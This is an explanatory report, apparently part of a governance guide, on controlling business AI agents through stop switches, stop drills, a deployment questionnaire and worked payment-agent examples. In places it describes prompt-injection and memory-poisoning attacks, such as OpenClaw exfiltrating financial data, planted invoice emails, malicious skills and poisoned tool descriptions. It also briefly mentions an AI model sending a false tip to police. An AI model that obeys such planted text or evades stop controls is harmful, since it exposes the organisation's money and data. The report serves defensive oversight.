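Even professional security teams can be slow to decide. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds but the decision to take a production system offline "can still take an hour". He was speaking about attacks by outsiders. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports research by the company Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average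 of eight minutes after the initial infection. It also says CISA urges organisations to designate in advance who may contain an attack.

Faster detection costs money. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the models it monitors. The shop could spend less by using ordinary software to compare refunds with complaints every five minutes. This would catch many payment errors but not a misleading email.

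The formula assumes that damage grows steadily, so it is little use for an agent that does all its harm in one action. TechRadar mentions a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, which went undetected for 72 days. A faster switch would have made no difference once the message had been sent. The same applies to leaked customer records, so the organisation has to prevent such actions or hold them for approval.

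#### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent a flood of unintended orders to the US stock market. The usual figures are a loss of more than $460 million in about 45 minutes of trading. That is about $10 million a minute, so a stop five minutes earlier might have saved around $50 million.

The average loss of $10 million a minute is only a guide, since the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares. The 45 minutes include detection, decision and effect, so it is unclear from them which was slowest. By most accounts, Knight's staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and one of their changes made the problem worse. At that rate of loss, a written rule to stop first and look for the cause afterwards would have been valuable.

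Knight's loss depended on how fast its software acted and how much each action cost. The same is true of losses caused by an AI agent, though Knight's software was not one and did not choose its own goals or tools.

### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a system for stopping models in its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* puts the delay after a decision to intervene at no more than 35 seconds. The design is useful to other organisations because it can stop a job without the job's cooperation.

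Control Room gives each research job a unique number. The job sends this number with every request for model output to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system marks it as terminated in Control Room, and the engine then rejects its requests. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research code, which is decentralised and changes often, is a poor place for a critical safeguard.

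The 35-second delay occurs because the system temporarily stores permissions to cope with the number of requests, so a job can briefly keep using a stored permission after someone has cancelled it. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, the engine denies all requests, a design known as fail-closed.

The figure covers only part of the time in the loss estimate, because it is measured from when Control Room receives the order and leaves out the time to detect the problem and decide what to do. In the September incident, the alert worked and the delay came afterwards. Control Room should make the technical part of such a stop more reliable, but a reviewer who isn't sure whether to use it could still delay the stop by two hours.

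Stopping a model's output also does not stop everything the model has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying research process may keep running without further output. A program the model wrote and launched a minute earlier could presumably continue, as could a request that another company's system has already accepted. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures on how often it has used the system or how many stops followed false alarms.

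Control Room covers OpenAI's research, not its customers' agents. According to Raj, the company has separate systems for taking down the models it offers to the public. A shop that uses an OpenAI model therefore cannot rely on Control Room to stop its refund agent.

The shop can copy the idea on a small scale. Before each refund or email, the harness checks with a simple permission service that the agent may continue, and does nothing if permission is denied or no reply arrives. With at most 20 refunds a day, the shop doesn't need to store permissions, so a stop can apply from the next action. For this kind of business, a check at the tools is better than one at the model, because the money moves through the tools. This fail-closed design also stops refunds when the permission service has a fault, so staff have to be ready to take over.

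The speed of a halt matters more for systems that act faster. At the average rate of Knight's losses, 35 seconds would have cost about $6 million. A firm with that much at stake needs limits that block bad orders before anyone has to give a command to stop.

### A stop drill

A stop switch that nobody has used may not work, and the person responsible for using it may not know that. A stop drill tests the switch by halting a working agent and independently checking that all its activity has ended. The agencies' October guide recommends drills for detection, response, recovery and reporting, though for more powerful systems than a shop would use.

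In an opinion column, Tsipursky proposes a drill to test whether a halt reaches beyond the visible agent. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, including a supplier notification and an account update that are still queued. Someone withdraws permission halfway through. The testers then check whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened. He warns that a green light on a dashboard is not enough evidence. He reports no results from running the drill.

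Homeland Security Newswire adds that organisations should run the test with several agents working together. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents exchanged messages and files, so testing one alone would not have shown what they could do as a group. If the shop uses one agent for refunds and another for stock, it should test stopping the refund agent while the stock agent is waiting for a message from it.

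The shop could run its drill on a Saturday evening, when staff are least likely to be at their desks. Beforehand, a tester sets up dummy orders and leaves the agent with one refund in progress, two in the payment queue, an email on hold and a task scheduled for 02:00. If the agent can use sub-agents, one of them should be working too. The tester then triggers an alarm, without telling the person on call in advance, and starts a timer.

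The tester should not be the person who maintains the agent. She also has to wait longer than the longest delay in any connected system before declaring that everything has stopped. Here she has to check again after 02:00, because a drill that ended at 20:00 would miss the scheduled task. The criteria below are a synthesis, and the times are examples for this shop.

| What the drill tests | Pass |
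|---|---|
| Reaching the holder | The holder or a deputy answers within 5 minutes |
| The decision | She orders the halt within 2 minutes of answering, without asking for permission |
| New actions | The logs of the payment, mail and order systems show no action by the agent more than 10 seconds after the order |
| Queued work | Neither refund is paid, the email does not leave, and the task does not run at 02:00 |
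| Sub-agents | Every delegated task has ended, and a message from another agent does not restart it |
| Credentials | Every system refuses each of the agent's keys and tokens when the tester tries them from another computer |
| Evidence | The logs cover the whole drill, including refused actions, and the agent's accounts cannot alter them |
| Handover | A member of staff has the list of half-finished cases within 30 minutes and can say what each customer is still owed |
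| Restart | An attempt by someone without authority to restart fails |

The drill fails if any row fails. If the bookkeeper stops the agent in ten seconds but the payment system still pays the two queued refunds, the shop has shown that it can stop the agent but not the payments already queued. Tsipursky recommends repairing the fault before giving the agent any more permissions. If the fault could cause a serious loss, the shop should also lower the agent's delegation level until it passes a new drill.

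The shop can also use these times in its loss estimate instead of guesses. If the holder takes 25 minutes to answer on Saturday evening, although she always answers within two minutes at work, the shop should use 25 minutes for every evening and weekend until it has a better arrangement. But the drill's alarm is artificial, so the result does not show how long staff would take to notice a real fault.

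A drill with a well-behaved agent may also be too easy. The agencies advise developers to expect that highly capable agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. The shop can make its drill harder by having the tester act as such an agent. After the halt, she uses the agent's old credentials to request a dummy refund directly from the payment system, tries to start a new copy of the agent, and looks for any other login the agent could have read. If any of these attempts works, the halt left a route open.

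The shop should repeat the drill when it adds a tool, changes the model or supplier, or appoints a new holder. A new deputy should run the drill herself before her first weekend on call, or she may discover during an incident that her login has expired.

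## Completing the questionnaire and checking the answers

The stop drill supplies the last evidence an organisation needs to complete the questionnaire. The form below splits the five questions into fifteen smaller ones, each with someone who can answer it and evidence that another person can check. Like the tables it condenses, the form is a synthesis. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, has published four questions to ask before an agent goes live. They cover the chain of delegation, the tools the agent can call, how its behaviour compares with its permissions, and the minimum record for every agent, but they leave out reversibility and stop-authority.

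### The form

| | Question | Who answers | Acceptable evidence | Answer that blocks deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | **Access** | | | |
| 1 | What can the agent reach, directly and through other accounts? | The administrator of each connected system | An inventory traced from the systems' own permissions | Nobody has traced what one of its credentials opens |
| 2 | Whose identity does it use, and when do its credentials expire? | The IT manager | A log entry that names the agent, and a register of expiry dates | It uses an employee's or administrator's login |
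| 3 | Who can put text in front of it, and where can it send data? | The security lead | Lists of sources and destinations, and a test with a planted instruction | Outsiders can write to it, and it can send confidential data anywhere |
| 4 | What can the software vendor see or change? | The contract manager | Contract terms, and test results for this product | The vendor can add tools without the organisation's consent |
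| | **Change and reversibility** | | | |
| 5 | What can it write, send, spend or delete? | The owner of each system | Permissions exported from each system, including its API | It can do something the mandate forbids |
| 6 | How soon would a mistake do lasting harm, and who would notice first? | The workflow's owner | The time staff took to find a planted mistake | The harm would come first, and the agent would act without approval |
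| 7 | Who can undo a mistake, and how? | The person who would make the repair | A dated restoration test | The agent can destroy the means of recovery |
| 8 | How much could one fault cost before somebody stops it? | The finance team | A loss estimate based on measured times | More than the person granting the mandate will accept |
| | **Authority** | | | |
| 9 | What is the agent for, who granted its authority, and when does it end? | The business owner | A signed mandate with an expiry date and a list of changes that reopen it | There is no mandate, or the person who signed it lacked the authority |
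| 10 | What limits apply, and what enforces them? | The administrator of the enforcing system | Test requests that the system refused | A limit on a costly action exists only in the prompt |
| 11 | Which delegation level applies to each action class? | The workflow's owner | A record of every check in the assignment rule | The requested level is above the maximum |
| 12 | Who approves actions, and can they spot a bad one? | The approvers' manager | Results from seeded cases, and the time available per request | Approvers lack the facts or the time |
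| | **Stopping** | | | |
| 13 | Who holds stop-authority at each hour the agent runs? | The holder | A rota with deputies and working logins | The agent acts alone when nobody is on duty |
| 14 | Does a halt end queued work, sub-agents and credentials? | A tester who does not maintain the agent | A dated stop drill | Any part of the drill failed |
| 15 | Who takes over the work, and who may restart the agent? | The workflow's owner | Named people, and a trial handover | Nobody can do the work by hand |

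A blocking answer applies to one action at one level. An agent that fails question 6 only for payments might still be allowed to match invoices, or to make payments that a person approves. Question 15 becomes harder to answer over time, because staff who no longer do a task can forget how. IMDA warns that employees may then be unable to run a critical process when the agent breaks down.

"We don't know" also blocks deployment until somebody finds out, so the form should distinguish it from "no". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogued 30 agents, used three labels for cases that a blank box would not distinguish: "None found" meant the researchers found no public information, "None" meant they confirmed that a feature was absent, and "Not applicable" meant the question did not fit the product.

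The person who wants the agent should not be the only judge of the answers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's (AIUC's) *Response to Consultation*, addressed to the Financial Stability Board, recommends that the agent's owner present the evidence and that someone not involved in developing or operating the agent challenge that evidence. AIUC has its own standard for agents and a commercial interest in more assessments, but its advice is sound, and a small firm can follow it by asking a manager from another department to do the challenging. AIUC also wants each review to end in a recorded decision, such as approved, conditionally approved, restricted or suspended.

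### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a building materials wholesaler wants an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, matches each with an order and a delivery note, and pays it through the bank. It pays 50 invoices an hour, averaging €1,200 each, from 09:00 to 17:00 on weekdays. That comes to €60,000 an hour and €480,000 a day. The accounts manager requests level 3 for payments, which would let the agent pay without approval within set limits.

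| | The wholesaler's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The invoice mailbox, orders, delivery notes, supplier list and bank connection. The trace also found a payroll folder, which IT has since closed to the agent | Pass |
| 2 | Its own account, with a bank token that lasts an hour | Pass |
| 3 | Any supplier can email an invoice. The agent can send only a fixed payment notice to the address on file | Pass |
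| 4 | The vendor hosts the agent. It must give 14 days' notice of a new model and obtain consent for a new tool | Pass |
| 5 | It marks invoices as matched, sends notices and pays accounts on the supplier list. It deletes nothing | Pass |
| 6 | Money leaves within seconds, and staff took four hours to find a planted mistake | **Blocks level 3** |
| 7 | The accounts manager can ask recipients to return money, but expects to lose 30 per cent | Pass |
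| 8 | €72,000, while the finance director will accept €10,000 | **Blocks deployment** |
| 9 | To pay for goods that have arrived. The finance director's mandate ends on 30 June 2027 | Pass |
| 10 | €5,000 a payment and €60,000 an hour. The bank connection refused test payments above both limits | Pass |
| 11 | The manager requested level 3 for payments, but the rule allows level 2 | **Blocks level 3** |
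| 12 | One clerk would have 72 seconds for each payment | **Blocks level 2** |
| 13 | The treasurer or her deputy. The agent is off outside working hours | Pass |
| 14 | In the January drill, the treasurer stopped all payments within six minutes | Pass |
| 15 | Two clerks can pay urgent invoices by hand. Only the finance director may approve a restart | Pass |

The €72,000 comes from a fault that the wholesaler's limits would not catch. At 09:00, a software update shifts the supplier list by one row, so every payment goes to the next supplier on the list. By the time anyone notices, at 13:00, the agent has sent 200 payments worth €240,000, each to an account on file and for a normal amount. Most recipients return the money, but some are insolvent or dispute the claim, and the wholesaler permanently loses 30 per cent of the total.

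**50 payments × €1,200 × 4 hours × 30% = €72,000**

Approval would not necessarily prevent this. A clerk with 72 seconds per payment would probably compare the account number with the supplier list, which is wrong. To catch the error, she would need an earlier copy of the list or the account number printed on the supplier's contract. The wholesaler would have to make such independent evidence available before hiring more clerks.

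### What a hold and a lower limit change

The wholesaler considers holding every payment for 24 hours and lowering the hourly limit to €20,000. The table shows the effects if staff find the fault after four hours, and if they miss the first day's check and find it at 13:00 on the second day.

| Arrangement | Fault found after | Wrong payments that leave | Loss | Highest level for payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
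| No hold, €60,000 an hour | 4 hours | €240,000 | €72,000 | 2 |
| No hold, €20,000 an hour | 4 hours | €80,000 | €24,000 | 2 |
| Hold, €60,000 an hour | 4 hours | None | None | 3 |
| Hold, €60,000 an hour | 28 hours | €240,000 | €72,000 | 2 |
| Hold, €20,000 an hour | 28 hours | €80,000 | €24,000 | 2 |

The lower limit reduces the loss by two thirds but does not make payments reversible, because the money still leaves before anyone notices. To keep the loss within €10,000 without a hold, the wholesaler would have to limit the agent to about €8,300 an hour, or six average invoices, and staff would have to pay the other 44.

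Running the agent at night as well could increase the loss from a fault. At €20,000 an hour for 24 hours, the agent could pay the same €480,000 a day, but a fault that began at 17:00 might go unnoticed until 09:00. In those 16 hours the agent could misdirect €320,000, and the wholesaler would lose €96,000, which is more than it would lose from a four-hour fault under the original limit.

The hold needs a daily check. At 17:00, a program could compare the queued payments with the invoices and an earlier copy of the supplier list, and the treasurer could cancel any that do not match. If a fault began at 09:00, the check would reveal it eight hours later, well before the first payment leaves. The bank connection should also keep the payments in the queue until the treasurer records that she has done the check. Otherwise, if she is away on a Friday, that day's payments could leave on Saturday.

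With these changes, the highest level for payments is 3. The expected loss from this fault is close to zero, and invoices are paid a day later, when suppliers usually allow weeks. The finance director can approve the agent on condition that the hold stays in place. The levels for its action classes would be:

| Class | Permitted action | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open invoices and the orders, delivery notes and supplier records they name | 3 |
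| Write | Mark an invoice as matched, with the old status kept in the history | 3 |
| Send | Email a fixed notice after the payment has left the hold | 3 |
| Spend | Queue a payment to an account on the supplier list | 3 with the hold and daily check, otherwise 2 with a properly equipped approver |
| Delete | Nothing | No permission |

A fixed limit may still be too high in a quiet month. IMDA describes a payroll agent at the data privacy company Terminal 3 whose authority covers only one monthly pay cycle. Before each cycle, the human resources director issues a credential that limits the total the agent may transfer to base salaries plus a margin, and the system blocks anything above that. The wholesaler could set a new limit each week by adding up the orders due for payment. Terminal 3's agent also works with employee reference numbers and never receives bank details. The wholesaler's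 bank connection could take a supplier number from the agent and look up the account itself, so an email with a fraudster's account number would not affect the payment.

### A read-only assistant for comparison

Suppose the same wholesaler wants an assistant that answers staff questions from manuals, contracts and sales reports. It stays at level 0 and cannot change or send anything, so questions 7, 10 and 12 need only one-line answers. Questions 1 and 3 deserve most of the work, because the likely failure is that a warehouse employee asks about a contract and is shown how much the directors are paid.

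IMDA describes a test of this kind at the property company City Developments. The consultancy Knovel Engineering checked seven user accounts against four areas of company data. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and, over several messages, asked indirectly about data those accounts were not allowed to access. For example, a user with access only to property data would ask about a hotel's revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. They also offered partly correct versions of the assistant's hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them.

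The wholesaler could let the assistant run at night without a treasurer on call, provided it passed such a test.

### Comparing granted with used permissions

After the payment agent has run for a month, the wholesaler can compare what the mandate permits, what the systems allow and what the agent has done. ISACA illustrates the difference with an agent permitted to draft replies to support tickets. To write better replies, it also looks up purchase histories, bills and old complaints. Its credentials allow these lookups, although nobody approved them.

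The payment agent handles 8,800 invoices in 22 working days. Part of the comparison might look like this:

| Permission | In the mandate | Granted | Used | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read new invoices | Yes | Yes | 8,800 times | Keep it |
| Read last year's invoices | Yes | Yes | Never | Keep it until the annual audit, then check again |
| Create a supplier | No | Yes | Never | Remove it |
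| Read supplier contracts | No | Yes | 212 times | Find out why, then change the mandate or remove the permission |
| Change a supplier's bank account | No | No | 3 refused attempts | Read the invoices that led to the attempts |

The comparison shows that the answer to question 5 was incomplete, since the agent could create suppliers all along. It also reveals the three refused attempts, which did no damage but may be signs of a prompt injection. Some systems record changes but not reads, so read access marked "never used" may have been used without being recorded.

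As a second check, ISACA suggests tracing one completed task back to the original request. The wholesaler could pick a payment from the bank statement and look for the invoice, the delivery note and the treasurer's check. If it can't trace the payment back to the request, the logs are not good enough to investigate a real incident. AIUC recommends recording tool calls with their results, the permissions used, and approvals and refusals.

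### Attempting forbidden actions

Logs show only what has happened, so someone also has to attempt actions that should be blocked. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) on the agent OpenClaw calls these attempts negative tests and recommends them because a network restriction can look correct but fail to work because of an underlying setting. The case study also recommends testing what happens after a refusal. If a user asks the agent to "clean up the folder", it should show what it would delete, wait for an answer, and leave the files alone if the user says no.

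In a test copy of its systems, the wholesaler could use the agent's credential to try to request a payment to an unlisted account, pay an invoice twice, release a held payment early, and edit a supplier's record. The systems should refuse all four. A tester would then email an invoice with the line "our bank details have changed" and see what the agent does.

AIUC separates evidence that a control exists from evidence that it works. In its example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, a settings file and a record of tool calls show that the control exists. To check that it works, an independent tester then attempts unauthorised actions, and the report includes the pass mark, the findings and any retest. The tester should set the pass mark before testing, or a near miss may seem acceptable afterwards.

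Testing the email once is not enough. Even if the agent ignores the line in 50 independent runs, the wholesaler can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that this message works less than 6 per cent of the time. IMDA recommends repeating tests with small variations. In its trials of computer-use agents with other Singaporean agencies and Google, hostile text from a chatbot sometimes led an agent to open arbitrary web addresses.

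A test copy can also differ from the live system. Before launch, somebody should compare the permissions in both and repeat in the live system any test that would do no harm even if the forbidden action went through, such as trying to open an empty folder that should be off limits.

### When to ask the questions again

Answers go out of date when the agent or its surroundings change. IMDA groups the triggers for a review into technical changes, business changes, poor performance and new legal requirements. AIUC's longer list includes changes in data sources, customer numbers and hosting, as well as newly discovered capabilities. AIUC prefers to repeat only the affected checks if the organisation can show that the other results still hold.

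| Change | Questions to answer again | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 3, 6, 8, 11, 12 | Run last month's invoices and the planted email through the new model |
| Prompt | 3, 9, 11 | Compare the old and new text with the mandate, then rerun the difficult invoices |
| Tool or connector | 1 to 8, 10, 11, 14 | Trace what the new connection opens, then repeat the stop drill |
| Owner | 2, 9, 13, 15 | Have the new owner sign the mandate, and cancel the old owner's access |

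IMDA suggests a light review for small changes to a prompt and a full one for a new model. But even a small change, such as deleting the sentence "pay only after delivery", can alter what the agent pays for. The wholesaler should therefore choose the review according to what the changed sentence controls.

A change of owner is easy to miss because the software stays the same. If the treasurer leaves, the agent keeps making payments, her phone number stays on the form, and her deputy may assume somebody has replaced her. The personnel department should have a list of the people named on each form, so a resignation triggers a review.

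### Singapore's OpenClaw case

IMDA's case study, published on 14 May 2026, applies Singapore's framework to OpenClaw, an agent that many people had already installed. OpenClaw takes instructions through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack and can read files, send messages and run commands. The advice draws on the experience of companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent, and of two Singaporean government agencies. It is guidance rather than a completed form for one deployment, so it contains no measurements of losses or of how long it takes to stop the agent.

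The default settings would fail several questions. OpenClaw inherits the permissions of whoever installs it and may take orders from anyone in a shared Slack channel. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities, over ten of them critical. People can extend the agent with downloadable "skills", and by mid-February a security firm had found 824 malicious ones in one marketplace.

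| Part of the form | What IMDA recommends | What the organisation still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An isolated machine, a dedicated account, and a proxy that adds real credentials to requests so the agent never holds them | Which data and systems this particular agent needs |
| Change and reversibility | Approval for irreversible actions, and rebuilding the agent from a clean copy after an attack | How long staff would take to notice and repair a mistake |
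| Authority | Narrow roles, approval gates in software, and tests of those gates | Spending limits, and when the mandate expires |
| Stopping | A kill switch that the agent cannot change or disable | Who may use it, who covers nights, and when to hold a drill |

Rebuilding matters because OpenClaw has a lasting memory. IMDA describes an attack that uses two harmless-looking messages. The first tells the agent to gather financial data in one place, and the second tells it to back up any such collection to an outside address. When the agent next prepares a financial report, it follows both instructions and sends the data to that address. Restarting the agent would not remove the instructions. Rebuilding it might remove them if the clean copy excludes the poisoned memory, but it would not bring the data back.

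IMDA advises people not to use the open-source version for financial transactions, which may explain why there is no spending limit. An organisation still needs one for the model supplier's charges. The case study covers access and testing well, but an organisation could follow all of it and still have nobody who felt entitled to use a working kill switch.

### Unregistered tools and new features

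An employee can install OpenClaw on a work laptop in an afternoon without telling anyone, and nobody can complete the questionnaire for an agent they don't know about. IMDA recommends issuing every agent's identity from one central system. This makes unfamiliar agents easier to spot, but it does not catch an agent that uses an employee's login. The IT manager can look for such agents in the list of outside applications that staff have connected to company accounts, in network records of traffic to AI providers, and in expense claims for AI subscriptions.

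When she finds an unapproved tool, she should first find out what it can reach and suspend any access that is plainly dangerous. A short approval process helps more than punishing the employee, which would teach others to hide their tools. An employee who wants help with drafting could answer questions 1 to 4 and receive a level 1 tool the same day, while the payment agent would still require the whole form.

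Registered agents can also acquire unregistered tools. ISACA recommends keeping a list of approved tools that records each one's owner, business reason, data access, known side effects, approved version and review date. The version matters because an update can add hidden instructions to the description of a tool that was safe when approved, and the agent reads that description when it chooses a tool.

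AI assistants can also arrive through software the organisation already owns. Suppose the wholesaler's accounting package gains an assistant that can "resolve overdue invoices". The package is already connected to the bank, so the assistant could have access to money on the day it appears, without a purchase to prompt a review. IMDA reports that the pharmaceutical company MSD confines AI features in its suppliers' software to that software by default, which prevents an assistant in one product from acting across the company's other systems. This would not protect the wholesaler, because the accounting package can make payments without using another system. The contract should require new AI features to arrive switched off, and somebody should read the release notes and check that new features are off when they arrive.

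### What buyers can learn from vendors

Buyers will struggle to complete the form from public documents. Staufer and colleagues collected information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025, including products from OpenAI, Microsoft and Salesforce. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries (56 per cent). For the business products, the share was 66 per cent.

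| What Staufer and colleagues looked for | Result for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Results of internal safety tests | None disclosed for 25 |
| Information on testing by outsiders | None found for 23 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | Documented for 20 |
| No documented way to stop it, although it acts autonomously | 4 |
| Monitoring of use | 12 offered none, or only warned users who reached a usage limit |

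The stopping figures are relevant to question 14 because, with some business products, the only documented options are to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A company that uses one such product for refunds and stock orders would have to halt both to stop one. It should find this out in a trial, before it relies on the product.

Staufer and colleagues studied documents and did not test how the agents behaved. A product may have a stop button that its public pages do not mention, and some vendors have probably changed their products since 2025. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments for only four of the 30 agents. A paying customer may get fuller answers, particularly before signing a contract.

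Even a cooperative vendor may not know everything, because most vendors buy the models their agents use. Almost all the agents rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The wholesaler's vendor can promise 14 days' notice of a new model only if its own provider gives at least as much. IMDA advises organisations to ask outside providers for limited credentials, a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If the provider has none of these, the organisation can limit what the agent does, for instance by denying it access to sensitive data.

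### How many organisations have such controls?

Surveys suggest that few organisations regularly test a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI, although most of these surveys come from organisations with something to sell or promote. ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 people worldwide who work in IT audit, governance, security, privacy and emerging technology. Only 12 per cent said their organisation had such a process and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*. Another 39 per cent did not know whether a documented process existed, according to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*.

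ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of respondents in the same poll did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32 per cent believed they could do it within an hour. For the wholesaler's agent without a hold, an hour would cost €18,000. These answers are beliefs, and a drill might show that halting the system takes more or less time than respondents think. Some respondents may also work for organisations where only another department knows the shutdown process, but a process unknown to auditors and security staff would be hard to use at night.

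The other figures are second-hand. ISACA cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 383 IT and security professionals, commissioned by Oasis Security, in which fewer than 25 per cent said their organisation had formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities. Infosecurity Magazine quotes a 2026 Deloitte report in which 21 per cent claimed a mature governance model for AI agents, while 74 per cent expected their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027. The article does not give the sample size, and "mature" could mean anything from a policy document to a tested stop switch. The surveys asked different people about different controls, so their results cannot be combined into one adoption rate, and none of them measured whether the controls reduced losses.

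### Is it only paperwork?

People who have filled in suppliers' security questionnaires will object that these forms often contain hundreds of repetitive questions, and that respondents learn to copy last year's answers. IMDA's account of the Singaporean company Cyber Sierra supports this complaint. Cyber Sierra built an AI system that answers such questionnaires using previously completed ones, company policies and a folder of evidence. At a large financial institution in Hong Kong, the system cut a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes.

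During development, the system made mistakes when it found several versions of a document, or an earlier questionnaire based on documents that had since expired. The developers added expiry dates and links between documents so that it would use current ones. The case shows that an organisation can produce hundreds of plausible answers without anyone looking at the systems they describe. If the buyer also uses AI to read the answers, a questionnaire could pass between two companies with hardly any human attention. The case does not show how accurate human answers are.

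The agent market has a similar gap between documents and tests. Of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' study, 25 had a documented compliance standard, such as a certificate for information security, but only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. A certificate can show the wholesaler that a vendor controls its employees' access to customer data, but not that the agent will refuse to pay an unlisted account.

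The form in this section could fail in the same way. If the accounts manager types "yes, tested" beside all fifteen questions, the wholesaler learns nothing new from an hour's work. The evidence column helps prevent this because evidence of a refused payment, a restored record or a stopped queue is much harder to copy from last year's form than a sentence is, especially if the reviewer repeats one test chosen at random.

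The wholesaler can also check what changes its forms have led to. The payment agent's form led to a closed folder, a payment hold and a daily check. If twenty forms in a row led to no change in any permission, limit or level, either all twenty agents were already set up correctly or the reviewers did not check them properly. Repeating the forbidden actions on two of the agents would help to tell which. AIUC similarly asks the Financial Stability Board to publish at least one case in which an institution restricted, delayed or rejected an AI system because the evidence or the controls were inadequate.

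The objection is strongest for low-risk tools. Answering fifteen questions about a level 1 assistant that drafts canteen notices would waste time and encourage people to avoid the process. For an agent that can move €60,000 an hour, a few days of testing cost far less than the €72,000 at risk in one morning.
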